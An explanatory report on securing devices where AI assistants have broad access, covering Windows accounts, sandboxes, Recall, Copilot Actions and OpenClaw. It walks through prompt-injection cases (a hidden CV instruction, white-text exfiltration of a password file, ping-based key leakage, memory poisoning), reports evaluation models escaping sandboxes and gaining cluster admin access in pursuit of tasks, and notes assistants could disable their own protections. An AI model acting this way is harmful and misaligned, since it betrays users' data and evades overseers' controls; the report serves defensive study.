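# Securing devices on which an AI assistant has broad system access

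## How devices are protected and what an assistant with broad access changes

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that acts for a user on a device or in the user's accounts. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly produced text for a person to read, but assistants now open files, run commands, install software, send messages and click through other programs. Many have broad system access, which means permission to read most of a user's data, run commands or control other programs, rather than access to just one folder or app. Security staff call a laptop, desktop or phone an endpoint.

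Endpoint security predates such assistants by decades and developed around a different kind of software. A spreadsheet program does roughly what its developers wrote it to do, which is generally what the user wants. An assistant's next action depends on the text its model has just read, some of which a stranger may have written.

### Accounts, administrators and sandboxes

To open a file, a program must send a request to the operating system (Windows, macOS, Android), which checks the program's rights and grants or refuses the request. On a desktop computer, those rights come mainly from the user's account. When a user, say Anna, logs on to Windows, the system creates an access token, which records her identity, the groups she belongs to and her account's privileges. Every program that runs on her behalf carries a copy, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, and passes it on to any program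 it starts. Her word processor can therefore open any file Anna can, including files it doesn't need, such as her tax returns and the keys she uses to log in to her employer's servers.

Administrator rights also allow changes to the machine itself, such as writing to protected system folders or changing the clock. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that Windows gives an administrator two tokens at logon, one with these rights and one without, and starts ordinary programs with the weaker one. If a program needs the stronger token, the screen dims and Windows asks the user for approval.

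The separation was incomplete because both halves of the account shared the same settings. A program without administrator rights could change an entry that a program with those rights would later rely on. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), written by a Microsoft employee, describes a replacement in which Windows keeps a separate administrator account whose rights last only for the task that needs them. Of the 79 known ways around the old prompt that Microsoft tested, the replacement wholly or partly closed 78. Both versions protect the machine, but they don't protect most of what Anna would hate to lose. Under the plain account model, a program can delete her photographs without administrator rights.

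Phones, by contrast, were designed to keep apps apart. Android gives each app its own user ID, as if it were a separate person, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the separation. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android blocks an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission. A sandbox is a confined environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. Macs fall in between. Apple requires every app in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox, and other apps also need consent before they open places such as the Documents folder, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*.

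A sandboxed program needs some access to things outside its sandbox to be useful. The image editor in The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), for example, has to open and save pictures in folders that the user controls, so the system must restore some of the access that the sandbox removed. The principle of least privilege limits this to the access the program's present task needs. For an image editor, someone can list that access in advance.

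Nobody can list the permissions an assistant will need in advance, because they change with the task. Sorting photographs requires different access from filing expenses, and the task often changes halfway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, attributes much of the difficulty of securing agents to this. Permission systems assume an app with a fixed purpose that its developer declares, but an assistant's purpose depends on what the user types. In practice, this leaves only the operating system's own limits, which on a desktop give the assistant the same rights as the user.

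Most of an assistant's broad access is there for tasks that nobody has set yet. *TClone* (2026), a paper on giving assistants copies of a desktop to work in, measured the access used in tasks such as browsing and coding. People and assistants both used roughly a quarter of the available system calls, which are the requests a program can make of the operating system. The files they touched were a tiny part of the disk, orders of magnitude smaller than the whole.

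Asking the user before each new step helps only up to a point, because people who see many prompts stop reading them or grant a broad permission to make them stop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious skill (an add-on of instructions and often code that gives an assistant a new ability) can exploit both habits.

### Antivirus software and EDR

Permissions and sandboxes are preventive measures that limit what any program can do, whether or not it is malicious. Other tools look for harmful activity that these limits did not stop. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes between protecting a system, detecting an attack, responding to it, and recovering what it damaged.

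Antivirus software is mainly preventive. It compares files with signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious software. On a Mac, the built-in tool, XProtect, does this when an app first launches, when the app's files change and when Apple issues new signatures. It blocks any program that matches and moves it to the Trash. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* also mentions an engine that analyses behaviour to find unknown malware, so antivirus software overlaps with the next kind of tool.

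Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on devices, raises alerts and lets staff intervene. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), the White House memorandum on how US federal agencies should adopt EDR, defines it as continuous monitoring and data collection combined with automated, rule-based response and analysis. The part of EDR that runs on the device, called the sensor, sends its records to a central server. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), which contains US certification requirements, requires those records to include at least logins, each program that starts, the code libraries it loads and the names of files it creates. It also requires that an analyst can stop a running program, and either disconnect the device from the network or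 quarantine a malicious file. The analysts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and responds to attacks.

A signature can detect a malicious file only if somebody has already seen that file or a close variant of it. EDR can catch an attack that uses no malicious file, if a rule or a person flags the sequence of events as unusual. An assistant makes that judgement harder because its normal work also produces unusual sequences of events.

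### The loop, and where the model runs

An assistant consists of a language model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program that turns some of that text into actions. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a command". The model returns the name of a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer for the user instead of naming another tool.

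*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the loop mathematically. At each step the assistant receives an observation O, a partial view of its surroundings, and updates its memory M with that observation, its previous plan and the outcome of its last action. It then samples a plan Z from a probability distribution, P(Z | M, O), and an action A from another, π(A | Z, M). The sampling matters for security because a request that went well nine times may go differently the tenth. The memory matters too, because M holds both Anna's instructions and the contents of a file she downloaded, and the formula has no term for who wrote each.

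The model can run on the device or in a data centre. If it runs in a data centre, the program on the device must send it the request, the conversation so far and the tool results needed for the next step. These include the text of opened files, the output of commands and often screenshots. Asking such an assistant to summarise a folder therefore sends the folder's contents to a company. What the company keeps depends on its terms and on whether it follows them, which nothing on the laptop can check. If the model runs on the device, documents don't have to leave the device for the model to process them, but their contents may still leave when a tool sends an email or a search query, or when the program reports usage data to its maker. Some products handle simple requests on the device and send harder ones to a data centre.

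For damage on the device the location makes little difference. A local model can delete the wrong folder just as thoroughly.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a file, message or web page that an assistant treats as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

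The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a field of a web form, such as the name field, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by marking the field as data, which the database engine will then never interpret as a command. They can't do the same for a language model, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Training the model to disregard orders in documents, or wrapping the documents in special markers, lowers the attack's success rate, but David C expects that it may never bring the rate to zero. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this pessimism, reporting that persistent attackers have kept getting past such defences.

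An injection can also outlast the conversation in which it happened. The same paper describes an attack in which planted text caused ChatGPT's Mac app to save that text in its persistent memory, the notes an assistant keeps for use in later conversations. From then on, the app sent the attacker's server everything the user typed.

Security researchers called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had special permission to write to its system folder so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did,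 so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

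That cure works because the compiler's programmers knew on whose behalf the compiler made each write. Whom an assistant is acting for depends on which sentence in the model's input caused the action, and nobody can reliably tell which one did. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". His article repeats a simple rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what one would give that party. An assistant would then have no powerful tools while reading mail from strangers. The rule is good, but it would prevent a fair part of what people buy assistants to do.

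The risk grows when one assistant passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user lets an assistant summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The assistant passes the request to a second assistant that handles finance, without mentioning that it had permission only to read. The second assistant has valid credentials and makes the payment. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

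### A folder with an order in it

Suppose Anna asks a cloud assistant to summarise a folder of documents about a flat she wants to rent. Somebody has added a sentence at the foot of one letter, in white type on a white page, telling the assistant to upload the password file in her home folder to a web address before summarising.

1. The model returns a call to list the folder. The operating system allows it, since Anna may list her own folders.
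2. The assistant opens the documents one by one. Their text, white sentence included, joins Anna's request in the model's input.
3. The model produces the next step. Often this will be the summary, because developers train models to pass over such sentences. This time it is a call to open the password file. The operating system checks the token, finds that it is Anna's and opens the file.
4. The model calls a web tool, and the file leaves the laptop over the kind of connection that her browser makes all day.
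5. Anna receives an accurate summary of twelve documents.

None of the protections malfunctioned. No administrator prompt appeared, because no step needed administrator rights. Antivirus software had nothing to match, since the letter contained no program and Anna had installed the assistant on purpose. An EDR sensor might have recorded the file and the connection, but someone would still have had to recognize them as suspicious.

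A sandbox that contained only the folder would have stopped the third step, and a short list of permitted web addresses would have stopped the fourth. Lists of what is permitted are easy to get slightly wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one called ping. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden instruction in a code file got the assistant to read secret keys and then ping an address whose name contained them. Looking up the address was alone enough to send the keys to the attacker.

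Sandboxes can also fail without any planted text. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards off, assistants ran in separate sandboxes that shared a service for fetching software packages. They used the service to communicate with one another and reach the open internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, all in pursuit of their evaluation tasks. The position paper concludes only that this sandbox had a flaw, not that capable models will get out of any sandbox. The flaw was that the shared service would forward requests the assistants could not make directly. This conclusion fits the facts, but it is still worrying because most useful sandboxes need a similar service.

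### Four sources of harm

Most security work focuses on outside attackers, who take over the assistant through planted text or other means to steal data or do damage.

The assistant can also do harm without an attacker, by misreading a request or choosing a drastic way to carry out a harmless one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats attacks and mistakes alike, on the grounds that a rule against sending out passwords should hold whichever one causes the attempt. This reasoning is right for anything the rule can specify in advance.

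The company that runs the assistant receives what the assistant sends to its servers and may store, study or profit from it in ways the user did not expect. This requires no break-in, because the user agreed to the access at installation.

Third parties such as advertisers, sellers and political campaigns also want to influence the assistant. They may pay the company that provides it for a place in its answers, or write web pages in the hope that assistants will read them. They want the user to choose their product, and the assistant still does what the user asked, but in a way that favors that product.

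Because the assistant inherits the user's rights, all of these are hard to tell from ordinary use. Suppose the log on Anna's laptop shows that at 14:05 a program running under her account opened her tax return and sent 200 kilobytes over the internet. She may have asked for help with her taxes. An attacker may have planted a sentence that made the assistant send the file, or the assistant may have opened the wrong one by mistake. The company may collect such documents to improve its product, or to match her income with an advertiser's offers. The log entry would be much the same in each case. The destination reveals little, because a cloud assistant sends data to the company's own server in every case except the attacker's, and an attacker can route the data through a service Anna already uses. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the attacker's case as "The agent is authorized; the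 use is not intended," which fits the assistant's mistake and the company's data collection nearly as well.

The five stories differ in why the file was opened, which operating systems do not record. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares assistants with operating systems, reports that an assistant typically has no identity apart from its user's, so the system cannot distinguish what Anna did from what the assistant did in her name. The paper adds that an operating system writes its audit trail where the audited program cannot change it, whereas the record of an assistant's session is a transcript that the assistant writes itself, which makes it weaker evidence. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the system store, with each operation, the chain of requests that led to it. This would help against attackers and errors but less against the company, because Anna's laptop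 has no record of what happens to the tax return once it reaches the company's servers.

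## Microsoft's Recall and the assistant accounts in Windows

Microsoft has encountered the limits of the Windows account model in its own AI products. Recall, which records what appears on the screen, stored months of a user's activity in one database that any program running under the same account could read. Microsoft later tried running Copilot Actions, an assistant that clicks and types, under a separate Windows account.

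### A searchable record of the screen

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, together with Copilot+ PCs, a line of laptops with a processor for running AI models. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the laptop recognizes the text in each screenshot and adds it to a database that the user can search. The search also works by meaning, so "apartment by the water" should bring back a page the user once viewed about a flat overlooking a canal, even if those words weren't on it.

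All of this happens on the laptop. CRN's *Microsoft AI PC Recall Feature Gets Security Update* repeats Microsoft's assurance that neither it nor anyone else receives the screenshots. That addresses the risk of a company collecting what its software captures. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) acknowledges that keeping the data on the PC "creates unique security challenges". Recall doesn't carry out tasks, so a sentence planted by an attacker can't make it send anything. The danger was that other software on the laptop would read the database.

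Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher and former Microsoft employee, examined the preview before its release. He found the recognized text stored unencrypted in an ordinary database file inside the user's profile folder. Disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, but once Anna logs on, Windows decrypts the disk for every program she runs. Beaumont then ran a common infostealer, malware that gathers passwords and files and sends them to a criminal. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had stolen the Recall data.

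Windows restricted access to the folder, but a thief did not need administrator rights to get in, as was first thought. James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, pointed out that the user owned the files, and a file's owner can change who may open it. Any program Anna ran could therefore give itself access. Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss-based security researcher, published a tool called TotalRecall that copied the screenshots and text and searched them. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* also describes the 2024 database as unencrypted and open to any app on the machine.

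An infostealer could already take Anna's documents and saved passwords. With Recall, it could also take a record of things she had never saved, such as a medical page she read once or a chat message set to delete itself. A stolen Recall database also covers the months before the malware arrived, which malware that takes its own screenshots can't capture.

### The redesign, change by change

Microsoft pulled Recall from the June 2024 launch of the laptops. According to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss, testers received a redesigned version in November 2024, and the general release followed in April 2025.

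The simplest change was to make Recall opt-in. The first version would have been on by default, but Engadget reported that users of the new version have to turn it on during setup and can remove it entirely. People who decline have no database to attack, but the change doesn't protect those who accept.

Microsoft encrypted Recall's screenshots and the text extracted from them. The keys are tied to the user's sign-in identity and to the PC's TPM, a security chip that holds keys so that software can't simply copy them. A thief or another account holder on the same PC who copies the files now gets unreadable data. This change alone would have stopped the original TotalRecall tool.

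Encrypted data has to be decrypted before anyone can search it, and malware could steal the keys during that step. Microsoft moved this work into an enclave, a protected region of memory. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates the enclave from everything else, so even malware with administrator rights should not be able to read the keys.

The enclave also needs a rule for when to decrypt. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, from June 2024, promised "just in time" decryption, only when the user signs in through Windows Hello, the Windows system for recognizing a face or fingerprint. This prevents a colleague who sits down at Anna's unlocked laptop, or malware that requests the database while she is at lunch, from reading it. A limit on the rate of requests is meant to slow malware that keeps trying.

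Filtering, by contrast, reduces what a successful thief would find. Recall is supposed to leave out passwords and card details, according to Winaero's *Microsoft details much improved Windows Recall security, finally allows removing it*. The filter has to recognize such details from their surroundings, and it misses some. When the technology site Tom's Hardware tried it in December 2024, Recall skipped the payment pages of two online shops but saved a card number typed into Notepad and a social security number in a loan application. The filter is worth having, but it isn't reliable enough to make it safe to type passwords into a text file.

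### What malware can still get

In spring 2026 Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, which gets at data from the redesigned database after it leaves the enclave. He did not break the encryption or the enclave, which he called "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. To show Anna her old screenshots, the enclave has to send them, decrypted, to AIXHost.exe, an ordinary program that draws the timeline on her screen. That program runs outside the enclave and without a sandbox, and Windows doesn't prevent the same user's other programs from inserting code into it.

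The attack starts with malware running under Anna's account, which might have come with a free game. It loads a small code library into AIXHost.exe, which requires no administrator rights, and waits for Anna to open Recall and show her face to the camera. The enclave correctly verifies her identity and releases the data, and the inserted code copies screenshots, text and other details as they pass through AIXHost.exe. It can keep copying after she closes Recall. Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database* quotes Hagenah as calling the vault "solid" and placing the weakness in how the data is delivered.

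According to a summary on daily.dev, Beaumont confirmed the finding and noted that the extraction set off no antivirus alerts. The one real improvement over 2024 is that the malware now has to wait until the user opens Recall. This makes somebody who turned it on and forgot about it much safer, but not somebody who uses it every day.

Microsoft reviewed Hagenah's report and closed it without a fix because it considered the behaviour consistent with the protections it had intended. Its position follows from the account model, in which code that runs as Anna and reads what Anna can read does not cross a security boundary.

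This describes Windows accurately, but it is a weaker defence of Recall, because Microsoft had promised something more specific. A report reposted on longform.social quotes the company's statement that the new design would restrict malware "trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication to steal data". Hagenah's tool steals data in just this way. Microsoft could also have put AIXHost.exe in a sandbox or blocked foreign code from loading into it, as it already does for some other Windows programs. With either measure, malware in the same account could still have taken screenshots, but the thief would have got only the pages Anna looked at that day and not the whole archive.

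The number of people exposed is limited for now, since fewer than a tenth of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in September 2026, according to the BL:UF. Microsoft also seems to be looking for a less intrusive version of Recall. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported in October 2026 on a test app called Context Vault, which users install from the Microsoft Store and fill by hand. The app takes no automatic screenshots, so a thief would get only what the user had chosen to add.

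### Apps that blocked the camera

One person decides to turn Recall on, but its screenshots include other people's words. Suppose Anna's brother sends her a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and sets it to vanish after an hour. If Anna uses Recall, a copy stays on her laptop. Her brother never agreed to that and has no way of finding out. Signal's encryption can't prevent this, because the app has to display the decrypted message for Anna to read it.

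Signal therefore began blocking Recall in May 2025, a month after the general release. Windows gave messaging apps no setting to keep a window out of Recall, so Signal used a flag that turns a window black in any screenshot, which video services mainly use to stop people copying films. Signal switched this on by default for Windows 11. This also stops Anna from taking an ordinary screenshot of a chat, and some tools for people with poor sight, such as screen magnifiers, may stop working in the app. She can turn the protection off after a warning.

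Brave, a web browser that advertises privacy, followed in July 2025 with a method that still allows ordinary screenshots. Microsoft had designed Recall to skip windows that a browser marks as private browsing, so Brave marks all of its windows that way for Recall. Its developers worried in particular about people living with an abusive partner who might know the laptop's PIN and could then search months of browsing. AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, added its own Recall block the same month.

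Operating system permissions mostly govern what an app may take from the user or from other apps. They put far fewer limits on what the operating system may take from the app. Anna can exclude particular apps in Recall's settings, but the developers of those apps, who know which windows hold sensitive material, had to use a tool made for films. That tool would presumably also show a black rectangle to an assistant that works by reading the screen, even if Anna wanted its help with that chat. Developers could make better choices if Windows let them allow a screenshot but refuse a permanent archive.

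### A second account on the laptop

Unlike Recall, Copilot Actions operates programs for the user. It uses vision to navigate a program and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, for example to sort files, update a document or send an email. Microsoft announced the Windows version in October 2025. It began releasing it on November 17 to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

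Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Windows creates a separate standard account, without administrator rights, for Copilot Actions. Programs that the assistant starts run under that account. If Copilot Actions ran like an ordinary desktop program, it would have Anna's token and all her rights. Anna shares files with the assistant much as she would with a relative who used the same PC.

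The assistant works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. This lets it operate a spreadsheet in the background while Anna writes a letter, with only a limited view of what she is doing. Each assistant gets its own workspace and permissions. In early test versions, people who tried to shut down while Copilot was busy could get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," because Windows treated the assistant's session as another user's.

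The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the computer, so a parent who turns it on also enables it for the children's accounts.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the setting, warns with unusual frankness that "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions" and that the result may be stolen data or installed malware. This is prompt injection, which Microsoft calls "cross-prompt injection". Microsoft recommends that people understand the risk before they turn the feature on, but an ordinary user can do little with that knowledge except leave the feature off.

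### Who may open the Documents folder

The assistants' separate account still had broad access to the user's files. When the news site Windows Latest (2025) examined the feature in November 2025, turning on the setting gave assistants read and write access to the user's personal folders. Microsoft's page lists these six folders as Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, and most people keep nearly everything they care about there. This access fitted badly with the principles Microsoft had announced the month before, under which an assistant would reach only what the user had explicitly allowed. Further down in the same announcement, Microsoft had disclosed that the preview would make an exception for such folders.

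Critics objected to the combination of open folders and a malware warning, and Microsoft changed the default in December. From preview build 26100.7344, Windows prompts the user for consent when an assistant requests files in the six folders. On each assistant's settings page, the user can choose to always allow access, decide each time or refuse. Windows Latest reported the change on December 17 and added that the earlier documentation had been unclear.

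The reports are correct that the default changed, but it is less certain that criticism caused the change. Microsoft didn't give a reason, and it had said in October that finer controls would come during the preview. Still, the timing suggests that the complaints at least sped up the change.

The new control is still coarse because its three options treat the six folders as a group. An assistant that needs one spreadsheet in Documents may therefore also get access to family photographs. This falls short of least privilege, and users who tire of the prompts can choose "Allow Always".

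### Containers, and how things stood in late 2026

In mid-2026 the support page still described the agent workspace as an experimental preview, off by default. By then Microsoft had shifted its effort towards a more general tool. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published in June, introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). The developer of any assistant can use MXC to declare the files and network addresses the assistant needs, and Windows then enforces that list.

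MXC offers several levels of confinement. Process isolation runs the assistant, or just the code it writes, in the user's own session but blocks files and addresses that aren't on the list. It is fast, and GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant for programmers uses it. Session isolation is similar to the agent workspace, giving the assistant a separate account and no access to the user's desktop, clipboard or keyboard. Microsoft also plans to add small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

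Microsoft released MXC for general use in October 2026. Its post *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives an example that involves no attacker. A programmer asks an assistant to update a website. The assistant needs to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works, and it may try to change them to finish faster. If the container's policy makes the settings read-only, any such attempt fails, and the assistant can't change the policy.

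How well the containers protect a device is harder to judge. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) noted that Microsoft warned developers in its June documentation not to treat MXC profiles as security boundaries yet. The general release four months later suggests that Microsoft has become more confident, but malware written to get around a rule may still succeed even if the rule reliably catches an assistant's mistakes.

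Other parts were still missing in October. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies for managing these containers across all of a company's PCs would come "soon". Microsoft also said "soon" about a feature that would let Entra, its identity service for businesses, distinguish an assistant's activity from a person's. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, another October post, used the future tense for Copilot's ability to act on a user's behalf.

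Assistants on Windows do not always run in a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding assistant that runs in the user's session. Windows can tag the assistant's processes so that a log shows which actions it took, and the developer can run the riskier steps in containers. Both measures are optional, and if the developer uses neither, the assistant has all of the user's rights.

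### What a separate account gains

In the earlier example, Anna's folder of rental documents contained an instruction in white text for the assistant to upload her password file. When the assistant ran under Anna's account, Windows opened the file because the token was hers. Under a separate assistant account, Windows would deny access because the file is in her home folder but outside the six shared folders. The assistant also couldn't reach the keys and browser data that programs keep elsewhere in her profile. A browser that the assistant started should open without Anna's saved logins, since those belong to her account.

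If the sentence had been a request for the tax return in Documents, the account would not have helped, because Anna has to share that folder for the assistant to read the rental papers, and an account doesn't restrict where the assistant can send things. An MXC list of permitted addresses could restrict that. The assistant can also delete or overwrite whatever she shares, by mistake or on a stranger's instructions.

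The account does close the gap that Hagenah used. On Windows, a program without administrator rights can't insert code into another user's programs, so a hijacked assistant in its own account couldn't insert code into AIXHost.exe and wait for Anna to open Recall, as it could from her account. Microsoft dismissed Hagenah's finding because there is no boundary between two programs run by the same user. But it has said that the agent workspace rests on recognized boundaries, which it will defend under its usual rules for security fixes. Microsoft should therefore patch a flaw that lets a researcher break out of the workspace.

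This separation makes an assistant safer but less useful. If it can't see Anna's mail or the bank account she is logged in to, it can do less for her, so she has a reason to share more. Microsoft already supports connectors, which link an assistant to other apps and their data. Windows asks permission before an assistant uses one, but each connector Anna approves gives a planted instruction another way to reach something valuable.

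Separate accounts bring a clearer gain in record-keeping. Under a shared account, no one could tell from the 14:05 log entry for the tax return whether Anna or the assistant had opened it. With separate accounts, Microsoft attributes everything done in the workspace to the assistant's own identity. An investigator can then quickly rule Anna out, but only if someone has turned on file-access recording, which is off by default in Windows. Microsoft's principles also call for a tamper-evident log.

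Such a log still doesn't show why the assistant opened the file. To find out, the investigator needs the request Anna typed and the text the model had read before it acted. A Windows account doesn't record either of these.

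## OpenClaw, an assistant that users install with their own full rights

OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that spread very quickly in early 2026, normally runs under the account of whoever installs it, whereas Microsoft gave Copilot Actions its own Windows account. OpenClaw can open any file and run any command that the user can, and by default it does so without asking first.

### Five names in ten weeks

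Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025 as Warelay, a small program for sending and answering WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced the later names through the project's files: CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained that "Clawdbot" infringed its trademark, so Steinberger switched to Moltbot on January 27. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw because he found "Moltbot" awkward to say.

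*OpenClaw security 101* (Sergey, 2026) reported that OpenClaw had more than 145,000 stars on February 5. Stars are bookmarks on GitHub, the site where the project publishes its code. Ten days later the count had reached 196,000, and Willison noted that 600 people had contributed code. Stars measure interest better than use, but few projects have grown this fast. On February 14 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw.

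### A chat app as remote control

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that runs all day on the user's computer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes how it handles a message. Suppose Anna is on a train and asks her assistant on WhatsApp for a copy of her lease. The gateway on her laptop at home receives the message, adds the chat history, the skills and the list of permitted tools, and runs the usual loop of model calls and tool calls until the lease arrives on her phone. The tools can run commands, operate a browser and message people she knows. They can also schedule jobs that keep running after the conversation ends.

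Anyone who can message the assistant can try to use it as Anna does. By default, the gateway therefore ignores messages from strangers and sends them a pairing code, which expires after an hour unless Anna approves it. The spring 2026 version of OpenClaw's security guide describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." In a group chat, every member Anna allows to use the assistant gets the same power over her laptop.

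The gateway keeps its settings in a folder called .openclaw inside Anna's home folder. Depending on her setup, this holds her WhatsApp login, the key to her account with the model's provider and passwords for other services. It also holds transcripts of her conversations, which the assistant uses to continue from one to the next and can index as persistent memory. Any program that can read Anna's files can read all of this.

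Skills mostly come from ClawHub, the project's public registry, and a change to a skill's instructions can take effect mid-conversation.

The developers chose to let the assistant run commands without approval. In their guide, they call this "intentional UX" (user experience) and don't count it as a vulnerability, because they designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per gateway.

### Control panels on the open internet

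Users manage the gateway through a control panel in their browser. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, but some people ran it on a rented server or opened it to connections from elsewhere. A stranger who got in had the same control as the owner and could read the transcripts, send messages in the owner's name and run commands.

Owners could expose the panel to the internet by accident. Many servers have a reverse proxy, a program that takes connections from the internet and passes them to other programs on the same machine. These connections appeared to be local, so the gateway trusted them automatically. The gateway now checks for the headers that a proxy adds, and doesn't treat a connection as local if the owner hasn't listed that proxy.

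An article on HackerNoob.tips, written by an assistant running on OpenClaw, put the number of exposed installations at over 40,000 in early 2026. By spring the figure was about 245,000, according to Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026). Neither figure separates gateways that required a password from those open to anyone, so the number of people at serious risk was probably smaller.

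The gateway now refuses all connections until it has some form of login, and the setup program creates an access token for it. OpenClaw's *Security* page notes that, in November 2026, the project's ready-made container images still listened on an exposed address by default, and it tells users to add a login. People who choose a container because it sounds safer therefore have an extra step to take.

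### One click on a link

The software flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker take over a gateway when its owner clicked a single link. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst described the attack. The control panel read a gateway address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address and sent the owner's access token. An attacker could therefore get the token by putting their own server's address in the link.

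The attacker's web page then used the victim's browser to connect to the real gateway, so gateways that accepted only local connections were also vulnerable. With the token, the attacker could turn off approval prompts and the sandbox, then run commands as the owner. The developers fixed this in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January.

The attack exploited an ordinary web flaw, which a patch fixed, and did not require a language model to misread anything. Eykholt and colleagues, who reviewed OpenClaw's February code, contrast this bug with a weakness that no patch will remove. The assistant runs with the user's rights and can reach its own program files, so a planted instruction could make it rewrite its settings and turn off its protections. The developers have since blocked the gateway's configuration tool from changing the approval rules, but an assistant that may run any command as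 Anna can presumably still directly edit the file that contains those rules.

### Skills that steal passwords

According to HackerNoob.tips, 12% of the skills in the registry were malicious in early 2026. The user has asked the assistant to follow a skill's instructions, so an attacker who publishes a skill doesn't need to trick the model into following them. Researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user noticing.

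The project responded by scanning skills. By February it was sending them to VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, and ClawHub later published its own scan report for each skill. The report in ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026) states that the scanner doesn't run the skill. It can therefore miss a skill that downloads its harmful part later. Plain-language instructions are even harder to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares them with scripts on web pages, which browsers load from a known address and then confine. An assistant has no equally reliable way to establish the source of a sentence in a skill or to limit its effects.

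The scanner also raised many false alarms. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in one month of spring 2026, and that about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Malicious skills still got through, and in late June *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new batch that included two infostealers for macOS.

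### The settings folder as loot

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken a victim's OpenClaw folder. The malware, which had not been adapted for OpenClaw, collected file types likely to contain valuable data. The stolen files included the gateway's access token, a private key that identified the device and a text file that described how the assistant should behave towards its owner. Anyone who has the token and can reach the gateway over the network can control it. The transcripts in such a folder may also contain far more information about a person than their passwords do.

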